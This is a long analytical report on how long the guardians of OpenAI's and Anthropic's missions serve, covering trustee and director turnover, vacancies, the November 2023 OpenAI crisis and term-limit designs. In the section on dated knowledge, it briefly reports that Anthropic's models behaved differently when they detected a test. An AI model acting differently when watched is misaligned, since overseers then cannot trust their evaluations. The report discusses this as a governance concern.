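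Members of a self-perpetuating board depend on one another, rather than on governments or voters as the judges in these studies did. Annual renewal by peers gives a member reason not to annoy the majority, though it gives managers no direct hold over that member. The colleagues most willing to refuse renewal may want to silence a critic, as Mehli Mistry's supporters could argue happened at Tata Trusts. No study cited here measures how renewal by colleagues affects dissent.

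The evidence on governors applies less well to boards. Governors work full time and face voters who can observe taxes and growth, while few outsiders can see how carefully a board member prepares. A board member who serves twenty days a year has worked only 180 days after nine years, fewer than a governor works in one, so four years may be enough for a governor to become experienced but not for a board member.

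Long single terms would also be harder to fill. A central banker gets a salary, a staff and a full-time post, whereas a part-time board member may refuse to commit to eight years or may resign halfway. After a resignation, the board needs a rule for the successor's term. A successor who serves only the remaining years and can never return may not stay long enough to be useful. One who can go on to serve a full term will again be under pressure to please whoever decides on the renewal. Giving every newcomer a full single term avoids both problems, though repeated resignations would gradually disrupt the staggering of terms.

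## How long do the guardians of OpenAI's and Anthropic's missions serve?

Most of the guardians have served for less than three years so far. In December 2026 the four trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had been in office for about 16 months on average, and five of the nine people who had ever served had left. Trustees serve one-year terms, which their colleagues can renew any number of times. At OpenAI, only one director stayed on the nonprofit's board throughout the crisis of November 2023, and the eight members at the end of 2025 had served a little over two years on average. Outside the OpenAI crisis, people have mostly left because of other jobs or conflicts of interest, and no one is known to have left either body because of a term limit.

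### One-year terms without a limit

Anthropic introduced the first five trustees in September 2023, after a year-long search by the company's board. The trustees have chosen their own successors since then. They serve one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues explained are meant to have their peers re-evaluate them frequently.

These rules were still in place when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to the final prospectus, as summarised in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), trustees serve renewable one-year terms with no term limit, and the sitting trustees fill the five positions by majority vote. They must give advance notice to the nominating and governance committee of the company's board. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Managers can therefore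 argue against a candidate before the trustees vote, but they cannot vote themselves.

Annual terms are a check only if colleagues sometimes refuse to renew them, and there is no public case of a refusal. When two founding trustees left in January 2026, the announcement said they had "concluded their terms". That wording would fit a refusal, a decision not to stand again, or an understanding reached when they were appointed, so outsiders can't tell whether the yearly review is a serious test or a formality.

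Trustees have little money at stake in renewal. Anthropic pays them for their time, but they hold no shares and receive none of the profits. A trustee who loses a renewal vote gives up a fee, some prestige and a say in who runs one of the most valuable companies in the world.

### Nine trustees in just over three years

The next table lists everyone who has served. The dates are those of public announcements or press reports, and months of service are counted to December 2026 for trustees still in office.

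| Trustee | Position when appointed | Joined | Left | Months served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation | September 2023 | December 2023 | 3 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | September 2023 | April 2024 | 7 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | September 2023 | January 2026 | 28 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | September 2023 | January 2026 | 28 |
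| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | September 2023 | Still serving | 39 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving | 18 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 | 7 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving | 5 |
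| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | Still serving | 2 |

The four current trustees have served a total of 64 months, an average of 16 each. Shah has served 39 of those months, and the other three average about eight. The founding trustees may have started a little before September 2023, because Anthropic created the trust's special shares when it closed a funding round that May. Counting from May would add one month to the four trustees' average.

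The trustees' average tenure of 1.3 years is far below the 7.8 years for independent directors of S&P 500 companies, but the trust is only 3.3 years old. The average could not exceed 3.3 years even if all five original trustees had stayed.

The trustees who left had served 15 months on average. That understates how long a trustee can expect to serve, because it leaves out those who have stayed. Dividing the 137 months that all trustees have served in total by the five departures gives a better estimate of about 27 months, or 2.3 years. At that rate, only about one trustee in fifty would still be there after nine years, so a nine-year limit would hardly ever apply. Five departures are too few for a precise estimate, and Shah has already served much longer than 27 months.

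Matheny and Christiano left within the trust's first year. According to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Matheny wanted to avoid possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano was leaving to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, on the day Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment (Anthropic, 2026). Cuéllar left that August for a job at Anthropic (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board*).

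At least three of the five departures were therefore related to a trustee's other work. The people Anthropic wants as trustees lead large organisations or advise governments, and their qualifications also bring them other offers and conflicts of interest. Changing the length of a term would do little to prevent such departures.

### Empty seats

The trust has five seats but has not had five trustees since December 2023. After Matheny and Christiano left, Anthropic said the trustees would elect replacements "in due course". The first replacement, Fontaine, arrived 18 months after Matheny's departure. Two more seats became vacant seven months later, and only one new trustee joined.

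| Period | Trustees in office |
|---|---|
| September to December 2023 | 5 |
| December 2023 to April 2024 | 4 |
| April 2024 to June 2025 | 3 |
| June 2025 to January 2026 | 4 |
| January to July 2026 | 3 |
| July to August 2026 | 4 |
| August to October 2026 | 3 |
| Since October 2026 | 4 |

Taken together, the trust's five seats have been empty about 30% of the time. For 22 of the 39 months it had three trustees, so two made a majority. All four of the directors it has put on Anthropic's board joined during those months. The choices weren't necessarily bad, but they were the trust's most important decisions, and it made them with two seats empty.

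Vacancies also reduce the trustees' first-hand knowledge of past decisions. Shah is the only current trustee who took part in choosing the first two directors, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. Fontaine was a trustee when the next two were chosen, and Bernanke and Stubbs joined after all four. If Shah left tomorrow, the longest-serving trustee would have 18 months' experience, and no trustee would have first-hand knowledge of the trust's first 21 months.

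Turnover has also changed the trustees' expertise. Christiano researched AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and founded an organisation devoted to it. The current four trustees made their careers in global health, national security, economics and physics. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that the trust was intended to have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

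The trustees' careers support that description, but they are a weaker guide to what the trustees will do. The trust's main task is to choose directors, and someone who has run a central bank or a large scientific project may be good at judging people and institutions. The trustees' backgrounds would matter more if they had to decide for themselves whether a new model was too dangerous to release. They also advise the company on such risks, and the loss of a specialist is harder to make up for in that work.

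### The trustee who joined the company

Of the departures, Cuéllar's bears most directly on independence. He joined the trust in January 2026, having served as a justice of California's Supreme Court and helped lead the state's working group on advanced AI models. He was planning to leave the Carnegie Endowment in July and return to Stanford University to run a research centre and a scholarship programme, but in August he instead became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

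As a trustee, he helped choose the people who oversee Anthropic's managers. Seven months after joining the trust, he left it to become one of those managers. If the trust has a waiting period for former trustees, it did not prevent the move.

Two directors joined Anthropic's board while he was a trustee, and the second gave the trust's appointees a majority. Nothing on the public record suggests that the prospect of a job at the company influenced either choice, but it is unclear from the announcements when he and the company first discussed one. A critic can reasonably point out that the other trustees now know such jobs are available, and a defender can reasonably answer that the company gained an executive who understands its mission.

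OpenAI had a similar case with Fidji Simo, who joined its nonprofit's board in March 2024 while she was head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. In May 2025, when she had served little more than a year, OpenAI announced that she would run its applications business. She started that August.

### The directors whom the trust elects

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and stockholders elect the other three. Since November 2026, the seven co-founders have had 50.1% of the votes in the stockholder elections. The directors' tenure matters as well as the trustees', because directors deal with the managers far more often.

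| Director | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | |
| Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | February 2026 | |
| Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug maker Novartis | April 2026 | |

When Narasimhan was appointed, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority of the board. That majority lasted about five weeks, until Kreps resigned. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) presumes that he had a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty five months later, when Anthropic filed to go public in late October.

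With that seat empty, the board had three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders. loops explains that under the charter in force before the company went public, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. For those months the trust had the legal right to elect a majority of the board, but its directors were not a majority. Keeping a seat filled can matter more to a mission-controlling board's power than how long any director serves.

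The trust also has a weaker hold on the fourth seat than on the others, and without that seat it has only three of the board's seven. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting, describes a check on the trust's power over one designated director of the four. If the trust nominates that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

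Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan had served about a year on average by December 2026. In October the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Liddell and Narasimhan, according to KSL. Both had joined that year. Dario and Daniela Amodei have been with the company since its founding in 2021. On most questions about Anthropic's past, the directors from the trust will know less than the executives they oversee.

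Directors may later have much longer terms than the trustees who choose them. Once most of the founders have left and their special voting share no longer exists, the board will split into three groups, with three-year terms ending in different years. Trustees would still come up for renewal every year. The trust can remove the directors it elects before their terms end, but longer terms could leave a director answering to trustees who had no part in electing that director. That has already happened to Hastings, since two of the three trustees in office when he joined have left.

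### What Anthropic has disclosed

For most of the trust's existence, outsiders knew about it only from Anthropic's description and the designers' article. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the company went public, objected that Anthropic had not published the trust's details and that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. The paper argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

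On 7 October 2026, loops noted that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public yet, and that either could contain further rules about choosing trustees or directors. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. The flotation documents then disclosed some of the rules, stating for the first time in a securities filing how long trustees serve and who appoints them.

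Disclosure matters here because it determines whether anyone outside can impose a limit. Morley and colleagues described three ways of changing the trust's rules as they stood in 2023:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough majority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent.

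None of these lets the company's managers or directors alone impose a term limit, as Magnum did at Ben & Jerry's. But stockholders who objected to the trustees' actions could in principle use the third method to shorten the trustees' terms. Anthropic said in 2023 that the required majority would rise as the trust's powers grew. Neither description gave the percentage, so readers can't tell how secure the trustees are.

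The 2023 design also let the company, as well as groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough, go to court to enforce the trust agreement. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's found that they largely lacked such a way to enforce the rules. A lawsuit could protect the trust's purpose from trustees who ignore it, but it wouldn't help someone who only thinks a trustee has served too long, because the agreement sets no maximum tenure.

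Anthropic has always called the trust an experiment, and defenders can fairly say that a new institution needs time to settle. Robinson, who had seen the trust's work from the inside for more than two years, wrote in the January announcement that he was impressed by how well the commitment to safety had endured as the company grew. But company announcements seldom include criticism from departing guardians, so his praise is weak evidence.

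### OpenAI before November 2023

Some directors left OpenAI's board for ordinary reasons before others left in a crisis. At the start of 2023 the nonprofit had nine directors. Three worked at OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The six outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; investor Reid Hoffman; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink; technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; former congressman Will Hurd; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University.

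Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had all left by that summer. Hoffman wanted to avoid conflicts with his investments in other AI companies, and Hurd ran for president. The New York Times later reported that the remaining directors could not agree on replacements.

Before the three departures, the board had six outsiders and three employees. Afterwards it had three of each, and a majority took four votes instead of five. On 17 November 2023 exactly four directors, the three remaining outsiders and Sutskever, removed Altman. If the board had filled the empty seats, those four would have needed at least one more vote.

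The board said it removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman lost his post as chair and resigned from the company the same day. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors pressed hard, Altman was set to return as chief executive and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

| Date | Directors | What changed |
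|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 9 | |
| Summer 2023 | 6 | Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had left |
| 17 November 2023 | 4 | Altman and Brockman left |
| End of November 2023 | 3 | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left; Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined |
| March 2024 | 7 | Altman returned; Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Simo joined |
| January 2025 | 10 | Paul Nakasone, Zico Kolter and Adebayo Ogunlesi had joined |
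| End of 2025 | 8 | Simo and Summers had left |

Seventeen people served on this board in three years. Only D'Angelo served the whole time.

### Who remembered what had happened

D'Angelo had joined the board in 2018, so by the end of November 2023 he had served for more than five years, while his two colleagues were new. He had taken part in the decision to remove Altman and in the talks that brought him back. To find out what the old board had known, the new directors could ask D'Angelo, their predecessors or the managers.

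When the outside directors left, they took their knowledge of OpenAI with them, while most of the insiders stayed. Altman had joined the board at OpenAI's founding in December 2015, and Brockman was again the company's president. When Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, he had served longer than any other director, counting both periods, even though the board was supposed to oversee him. Research on legislatures would predict this problem after a mass departure.

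The new board commissioned an investigation that substituted for some of the missing knowledge. Taylor and Summers oversaw the work by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed former directors and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman, and his conduct did not require his removal.

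An outside investigation can recover what people said and wrote about a particular event without relying on the chief executive's recollection. It is less likely to recover everyday knowledge, such as which assurances from managers had proved reliable over the years. Toner and McCauley continued to defend their decision in public after the summary appeared, so the former directors and their successors did not reach a shared account.

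Some observers think these events prove that a nonprofit board cannot control a company whose staff and investors want something else. Others think the old board was inexperienced and handled a justified decision badly. Both views are compatible with the membership record, which shows that the board had shrunk before the crisis, four people made the decision, and one of them remained afterwards.

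### The OpenAI Foundation's board

In October 2025 OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. Larry Summers resigned from the foundation's board the following month over his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein, which left eight directors at the end of the year.

| Director | Background | Joined | Years served by December 2025 |
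|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Head of Quora | April 2018 | 7.7 |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | November 2023 | 2.1 |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | March 2024 | 1.8 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 | 1.8 |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | March 2024 | 1.8 |
| Paul Nakasone | Former head of the National Security Agency | June 2024 | 1.5 |
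| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University | August 2024 | 1.3 |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Head of Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm | January 2025 | 0.9 |

In December 2025, the eight directors had served an average of 2.3 years, or 1.6 without D'Angelo. These averages count only Altman's current period of service. Including the almost eight years he served before his dismissal would raise the board's average to 3.3 years. If all eight directors stayed until December 2026, the average would also be 3.3 years, without counting Altman's earlier service.

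The two bodies compare as follows, a year apart.

| | Anthropic's trust, December 2026 | OpenAI Foundation, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 4, with one vacancy | 8 |
| Average tenure | 1.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Average without the longest-serving member | 0.7 years | 1.6 years |
| Longest-serving member | Shah, 3.3 years | D'Angelo, 7.7 years |
| Members who also sit on the company's board | None | 7 |

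Each average depends heavily on one person. The other members of each body have served for less than three years, the length of a single term on an ordinary nonprofit board.

OpenAI has been less specific than Anthropic about terms. When it announced new directors in 2024 and 2025, it did not say how long any of them would serve. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law a director normally serves until a successor takes over, unless the director resigns or is removed first. Any fixed term or term limit would have to come from the nonprofit's governing documents.

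The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the restructuring and obtained commitments from OpenAI. They could have asked for a term limit, as Pennsylvania's attorney general did at the Hershey Trust, but the conditions Delaware announced dealt with matters such as safety, control of the company and overlap between the two boards.

At the end of 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The exception was Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee and could attend the company board's meetings as an observer. Delaware's conditions required that, by a year after the restructuring, at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of that committee, not sit on the company's board. OpenAI therefore needed at least one more Foundation director who was not on the company's board by 28 October 2026.

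Because seven directors sit on both the OpenAI Foundation's board and the company's, turnover affects OpenAI differently than Anthropic. When one of the seven leaves, both boards may lose that person's knowledge on the same day. When an Anthropic trustee leaves, the company's directors stay and can tell the new trustee what the board has been doing. The Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, but seven of the eight people voting would be deciding about a board they sit on. Their seats on the company's board also let them learn firsthand what the company is doing, whereas Anthropic's trustees have to ask for that information.

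Of the outside directors at the end of 2025, D'Angelo was also the only one who had joined before Altman became chief executive in 2019. Every other outside director was co-opted by the measure that Coles and colleagues used for listed companies, though Taylor and Summers joined through a negotiation in which Altman did not get everything he wanted. If D'Angelo stays on the board, he will reach nine years of service in April 2027. A nine-year limit that counted past service, like the one at Ben & Jerry's, would then remove the only outside director who served on the board before November 2023. No other outside director would reach the limit until late 2032. Altman has already passed nine years if both of his periods on the board count.

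## Do fast-moving AI developers need rotation or continuity?

AI developers would probably gain more from steadier boards than from faster turnover. Board members' knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, and they can form ties to management within months, but no workable term limit is short enough to fix either problem. The arguments for continuity have better support, though most are arguments against empty seats and sudden departures rather than against term limits. Researchers have written a lot about the powers of the bodies that oversee OpenAI and Anthropic, but very little about how long their members should serve.

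### Knowledge that dates and risks that change

In April 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) listed AI systems pretending to be safe during tests as a possible future problem. By October 2026, Anthropic was warning investors that its models had behaved differently when they detected a test (Gadinis, 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*). A director who was fully up to date when starting a six-year term in April 2023 would have seen this risk go from speculation to an investor disclosure with two and a half years left to serve.

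Supporters of rotation see this as a reason to keep bringing in new people. Suslava and colleagues found that valuations at research-intensive companies peaked at an average tenure of about three years, which partly supports this view. But turnover is too slow to keep a board's technical knowledge current. If such knowledge lasts two years, a five-seat board that relied on new members for it would need a two-year limit. It would have to find an average of 2.5 new members a year, and its average member would have served only one year.

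Members can also keep learning after they join, but those who keep up best usually work in the field, which creates conflicts of interest. Both AI safety experts on Anthropic's trust, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, left within its first year because of their other work.

A board can get technical knowledge from advisers instead of new directors. Schuett and his co-authors suggest commissioning outside audits or inviting the company's safety engineers to explain test results to the board, much as a Microsoft committee on AI ethics invites engineers. Anthropic's trustees could ask for both, since Morley and colleagues report that they can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. But an engineer who works for the chief executive is a poor source of criticism of the chief executive's plans, so outside experts would be better for the most contested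 questions. The board also needs at least one member who can tell good technical advice from bad, though that member does not have to be new.

Long-serving members' knowledge also goes out of date. Anthropic has warned that it may lose sight of its own processes as its Claude models write most of its code. A member who remembers how the company checked a model three years ago may know little about how it does so today. Knowledge of people, such as which managers report bad news early, lasts longer.

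The case for rotation is stronger when the risks change. The trust's recent appointments have followed the spread of AI into new areas. When Richard Fontaine was appointed in 2025, Anthropic cited AI's growing effect on national security. When Ben Bernanke was appointed in July 2026, Anthropic said his judgement would help it anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. Christopher Stubbs, who joined that October, has written about how to keep research reproducible when AI models give different answers to the same question, as Kahn reported.

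All three filled empty seats, so nobody had to leave to make room for them. But with only five seats, a body that keeps adding experts on new risks can run short of experts on old ones, as the trust has with AI safety. Reserving one seat for an AI safety specialist would address this, but a term limit would not, because it doesn't determine who is appointed next.

### Ties that form within months

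Directors who protect an AI developer's mission may also lose their independence unusually fast, because the company may be worth more than a trillion dollars, its managers are famous, and its decisions are urgent. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, worries about OpenAI Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

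If ties do form that fast, a limit measured in years comes too late. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had been a trustee for seven months when he left to become an executive at Anthropic. A three-year limit would not have affected him, but a waiting period before former trustees could work for the company would have. Rotation could even make the problem of later jobs worse, because it produces more former members, each of whom will have spent part of their service considering what to do next. If nobody leaves early, a five-seat body produces about 11 former members in twenty years with a nine-year limit and about 33 with a three-year limit.

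Aprill's concern also has little to do with how long directors serve, because a director who sits on both boards faces the company's commercial pressures from the first meeting. OpenAI has eased this slightly by keeping some Foundation directors off the company's board. Zico Kolter was the only one at the end of 2025, and Christiano became the second when he joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. Christiano attends the company board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

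### Founders stay and promises change

The case for continuity starts with the people the guardians oversee. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October filing that its founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

If Anthropic's trustees adopted a nine-year limit and their starting dates were evenly spread, their average tenure could never exceed about 4.5 years. By 2036, a founder still in office would have been at the company for fifteen years, more than three times as long as the average trustee. Without a limit, the current trustees could all stay, and their average tenure would be more than eleven years by then.

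Every trustee, and every director the trust has elected, joined after Dario Amodei became Anthropic's chief executive, so they are all already co-opted by Coles and colleagues' measure. The common objection that term limits can raise the share of co-opted directors therefore doesn't apply here.

Long service alongside the same founders also has risks, as Huang and Hilary's results for founder-led companies suggest. A guardian who has known the founders for fifteen years may notice when they avoid a question but be too fond of them to insist on an answer.

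The other part of the case concerns safety promises, which AI developers revise often. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules linking safety measures to what its models can do, in September 2023. The third version, in early 2026, dropped a binding promise to halt development if the company's safeguards fell behind. Of the three trustees then in office, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, had been there for the first version. All the directors elected by the trust had joined since, while the founders had been there for both versions.

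*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that Anthropic also changed its policy without clearly acknowledging it when it began to advance the frontier of AI. The post recalls that Anthropic once committed to plan for pessimistic scenarios and to call for a pause if the evidence supported one. The company's leaders have since expressed strong optimism that AI can be controlled, and the post finds no clear account of how the company would decide to stop scaling up its models.

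But the author could build that case from Anthropic's own published writings. Written records are enough to compare a company's conduct with its public promises. They are less useful for establishing what managers say in private, such as how strictly they intend to interpret a vague clause. A member who heard those conversations is hard to replace unless the minutes are unusually detailed.

Records work best when someone outside the board keeps them and can act on them. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), OpenAI made twenty concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware before its restructuring. Both offices have the memoranda listing those concessions on file, so state officials would still know what the company had agreed to if every director of the OpenAI Foundation left. No outside body plays this role for the part of Anthropic's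 safety policy that the company can change on its own, so that part depends more on the memory and determination of the people responsible for guarding it.

### How long it takes to learn a secretive company

Candidates for most boards can prepare by reading about the organisation, but this is harder with AI developers. Aprill points out that the law requires OpenAI to publish so little that it is hard to judge how well it is governed. Anthropic has to disclose more now that its shares trade publicly, but much of what its guardians need to know, such as unreleased models' abilities and security weaknesses, will stay secret for good reasons.

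Schuett and colleagues expect outside boards to need more time than internal ones to get information and understand a company's norms and culture. Anthropic's trustees have a contractual right to information, but a new trustee has to know what to ask for, and the company can withhold some information, for example to protect customers' confidentiality or avoid a clearly unreasonable effort.

How long a new board member takes to understand an AI developer well enough to challenge its managers depends on how many hours the member works. Schuett and colleagues describe boards whose members work full time, 15 to 20 hours a week, or only an hour or two a week. If a newcomer needed 200 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, this would take about five weeks full time but about two to four years at an hour or two a week.

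| Hours per week | Time needed to learn the company | Share of a three-year term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 weeks | 64% |
| 15 | 13 weeks | 9% |
| 40 | 5 weeks | 3% |

A board of very part-time members therefore needs long service, while a board whose members work two days a week can rotate them much more often. More hours also give members time to keep their technical knowledge current, but requiring those hours leaves fewer people to choose from. Schuett and colleagues expect few qualified candidates to accept full-time work, because the expertise is scarce and most people who have it are busy. Most of the trust's seats have gone to heads of large organisations, who could hardly give it two days a week.

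### A crisis before the replacement is ready

Boards may need experienced members soon. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that rapid acceleration in AI could lead to a catastrophic loss of human control "in the very near term". He cited OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own estimate ranged from several months to several years.

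Anthropic's trust had all five trustees for only three of its first 39 months, so a crisis at a random time in that period would probably have come when at least one seat was vacant.

The people who guard OpenAI's mission might have very little time to decide in a crisis. Under the company's safety framework, Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. To use that power well, the committee's members must understand the evidence and trust their own reading of it enough to overrule people who know the model far better, so a member who joined last month would probably hesitate.

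This is a strong argument against vacancies but a weaker one against term limits. A director can resign at any time, whereas everyone knows years in advance when a term limit will apply. The board can choose the successor early and let that person attend meetings as an observer for six months. It can also let a departing member stay until the successor takes over, but that extension should have a deadline. Some South Korean companies used such a rule to keep directors whom the law had meant to remove.

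Christiano's forecast also affects how much a limit would matter. If the most dangerous period comes within a few years, nearly all current directors could serve through it under any ordinary limit. If progress is slower, the same people could still be in office in the late 2030s, and entrenchment would be a more serious risk. A limit adopted now that first applies in 2032 would have almost no effect in the first case but would help in the second. It would also avoid the problem at Ben & Jerry's, where the owner wrote the limit already knowing whom it would remove.

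### What nine years means at a young company

Anthropic is less than six years old and its trust is just over three, so a nine-year limit could not affect any trustee before September 2032. OpenAI turns eleven in December 2026, so nine years is most of its history and covers its growth from a small research laboratory to one of the world's most valuable businesses. Nine years is less than a fifth of the history of Ben & Jerry's, which was founded in 1978.

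The age of the company is not a reason to reject the nine-year figure, though. Codes use it as a rough guide to when a director's ties to management may have become too close, and those ties do not necessarily form faster in a fast-changing industry. If they depend on time spent together, the number of meetings matters more than the pace of technology.

A director who spends 60 days a year with a company's managers sees as much of them in three years as one who spends 20 days a year does in nine. But the busier director also learns three times as fast. In the quadratic model of company value, if both learning and deference happen *k* times as quickly, the best average tenure falls from *T* to *T*/*k*, or from ten years to 3.3 when *k* is 3. More intense contact could therefore justify a shorter limit without changing the balance between knowledge and independence.

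No researcher seems to have measured how fast the guardians of an AI developer learn or grow close to its managers, so a developer that adopted a nine-year limit would be borrowing a convention from other industries. The practical advantage is that nobody could easily accuse the company of choosing the number to remove a particular critic, provided years already served didn't count toward the limit.

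### Five seats over six years

A worked example shows how much the design of terms matters for a body the size of Anthropic's trust. It compares one-year terms that members can renew without limit, three-year terms that they can renew once, and single six-year terms with spaced starting dates. The example assumes the following:

- The body is already established, with members' starting dates spread as evenly as each design allows.
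- It fills every vacancy at once, and each newcomer starts a full set of terms.
- Nobody resigns, dies or loses a seat for misconduct.
- Colleagues renew one-year terms either 95% or 80% of the time. A single review after three years is as strict as three yearly ones together, so it renews 86% (0.95³) or 51% (0.8³) of members.

| Design | Openings per year | Openings in six years | Members with at least three years' service |
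|---|---|---|---|
| One-year terms, 95% renewed | 0.25 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| One-year terms, 80% renewed | 1.0 | 6 | 2.6 |
| Two three-year terms, 86% renewed | 0.9 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Two three-year terms, 51% renewed | 1.1 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| Single six-year terms | 0.83 | 5 | 2.5 |

On a five-seat board with one-year terms, if each member has a chance *p* of being renewed, an average of 5(1 − *p*) seats open each year and 5*p*³ members have at least three years' service. If members serve three-year terms that can be renewed once, with chance *q*, an average of 5/(3 + 3*q*) seats open each year and 5*q*/(1 + *q*) members have at least three years' service.

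One-year terms can produce the most stable body in the table or one of the least stable, depending on how willing colleagues are to refuse a renewal. Only one or two seats open in six years if colleagues are lenient, but if they are strict, the averages are close to those for single six-year terms.

Spaced six-year terms keep experienced members on the body more reliably than one-year terms with 80% renewal, a difference the averages don't show. With the six-year terms, one seat opens in five of every six years and none in the sixth, and two or three members always have at least three years' service. Departures can cluster under the one-year terms. If each member's renewal is independent of the others', the body will have fewer than two members with at least three years' service about 17% of the time.

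A new body needs a transition to reach this pattern. Its first five members could serve two, three, four, five and six years. The European Central Bank's first executive board also had terms of different lengths. Under any design, no member can have three years' service until the body is three years old.

Resignations affect turnover and experience far more than the choice of terms does. Anthropic's trust has had five departures in 137 months of combined service. If every member of the five-seat body left at that rate, with the same chance of leaving each month, and colleagues renewed everyone who wanted to stay, an average of 2.2 seats would open each year without a term limit. On average, 1.3 members would have at least three years' service. A six-year maximum would change those figures to 2.4 and 1.1.

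At that rate of resignation, abolishing the limit would add only about 0.3 experienced members. Keeping the limit and halving resignations would add 0.6, bringing the number to 1.7. A body in this position would gain more by recruiting people with fewer competing commitments, or by paying them enough to give some up, than by changing its terms.

### What researchers and commentators have proposed

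Schuett and colleagues' 2023 paper contains the most direct discussion of how members should leave an AI oversight body. They wrote it before the crisis at OpenAI and before Anthropic announced its trust, and they focused mostly on ethics boards that advise a company or review its decisions. They list three ways to leave: a term expires, the member resigns, or others remove the member. They do not recommend a term length.

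One example of fixed terms is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Members serve three-year terms and can be reappointed twice, for a maximum of nine years. A committee of the board recommends whether to renew or remove members. This resembles the review by colleagues at Anthropic's trust, but the Oversight Board has longer terms and a limit on total service.

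The paper is firmer on removal, which it says should require a special majority and a special reason, and should never be a response to a member's substantive decisions. Renewable terms leave a gap in this protection, because colleagues who cannot remove a critic can wait until the term ends and decline to renew it, usually without giving a reason. With one-year terms, they would wait six months on average. A single long term would close the gap, as would requiring colleagues to explain each refusal in writing.

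Some of the boards in the paper closed or lost most of their members before term lengths could matter. Google closed an advisory council one week after announcing it, following protests over its membership. Nine of the eleven members of a board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned together in 2022 because the company had announced a plan for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations drew public attention to the plan but removed most of the people who knew how Axon had treated the board's earlier advice.

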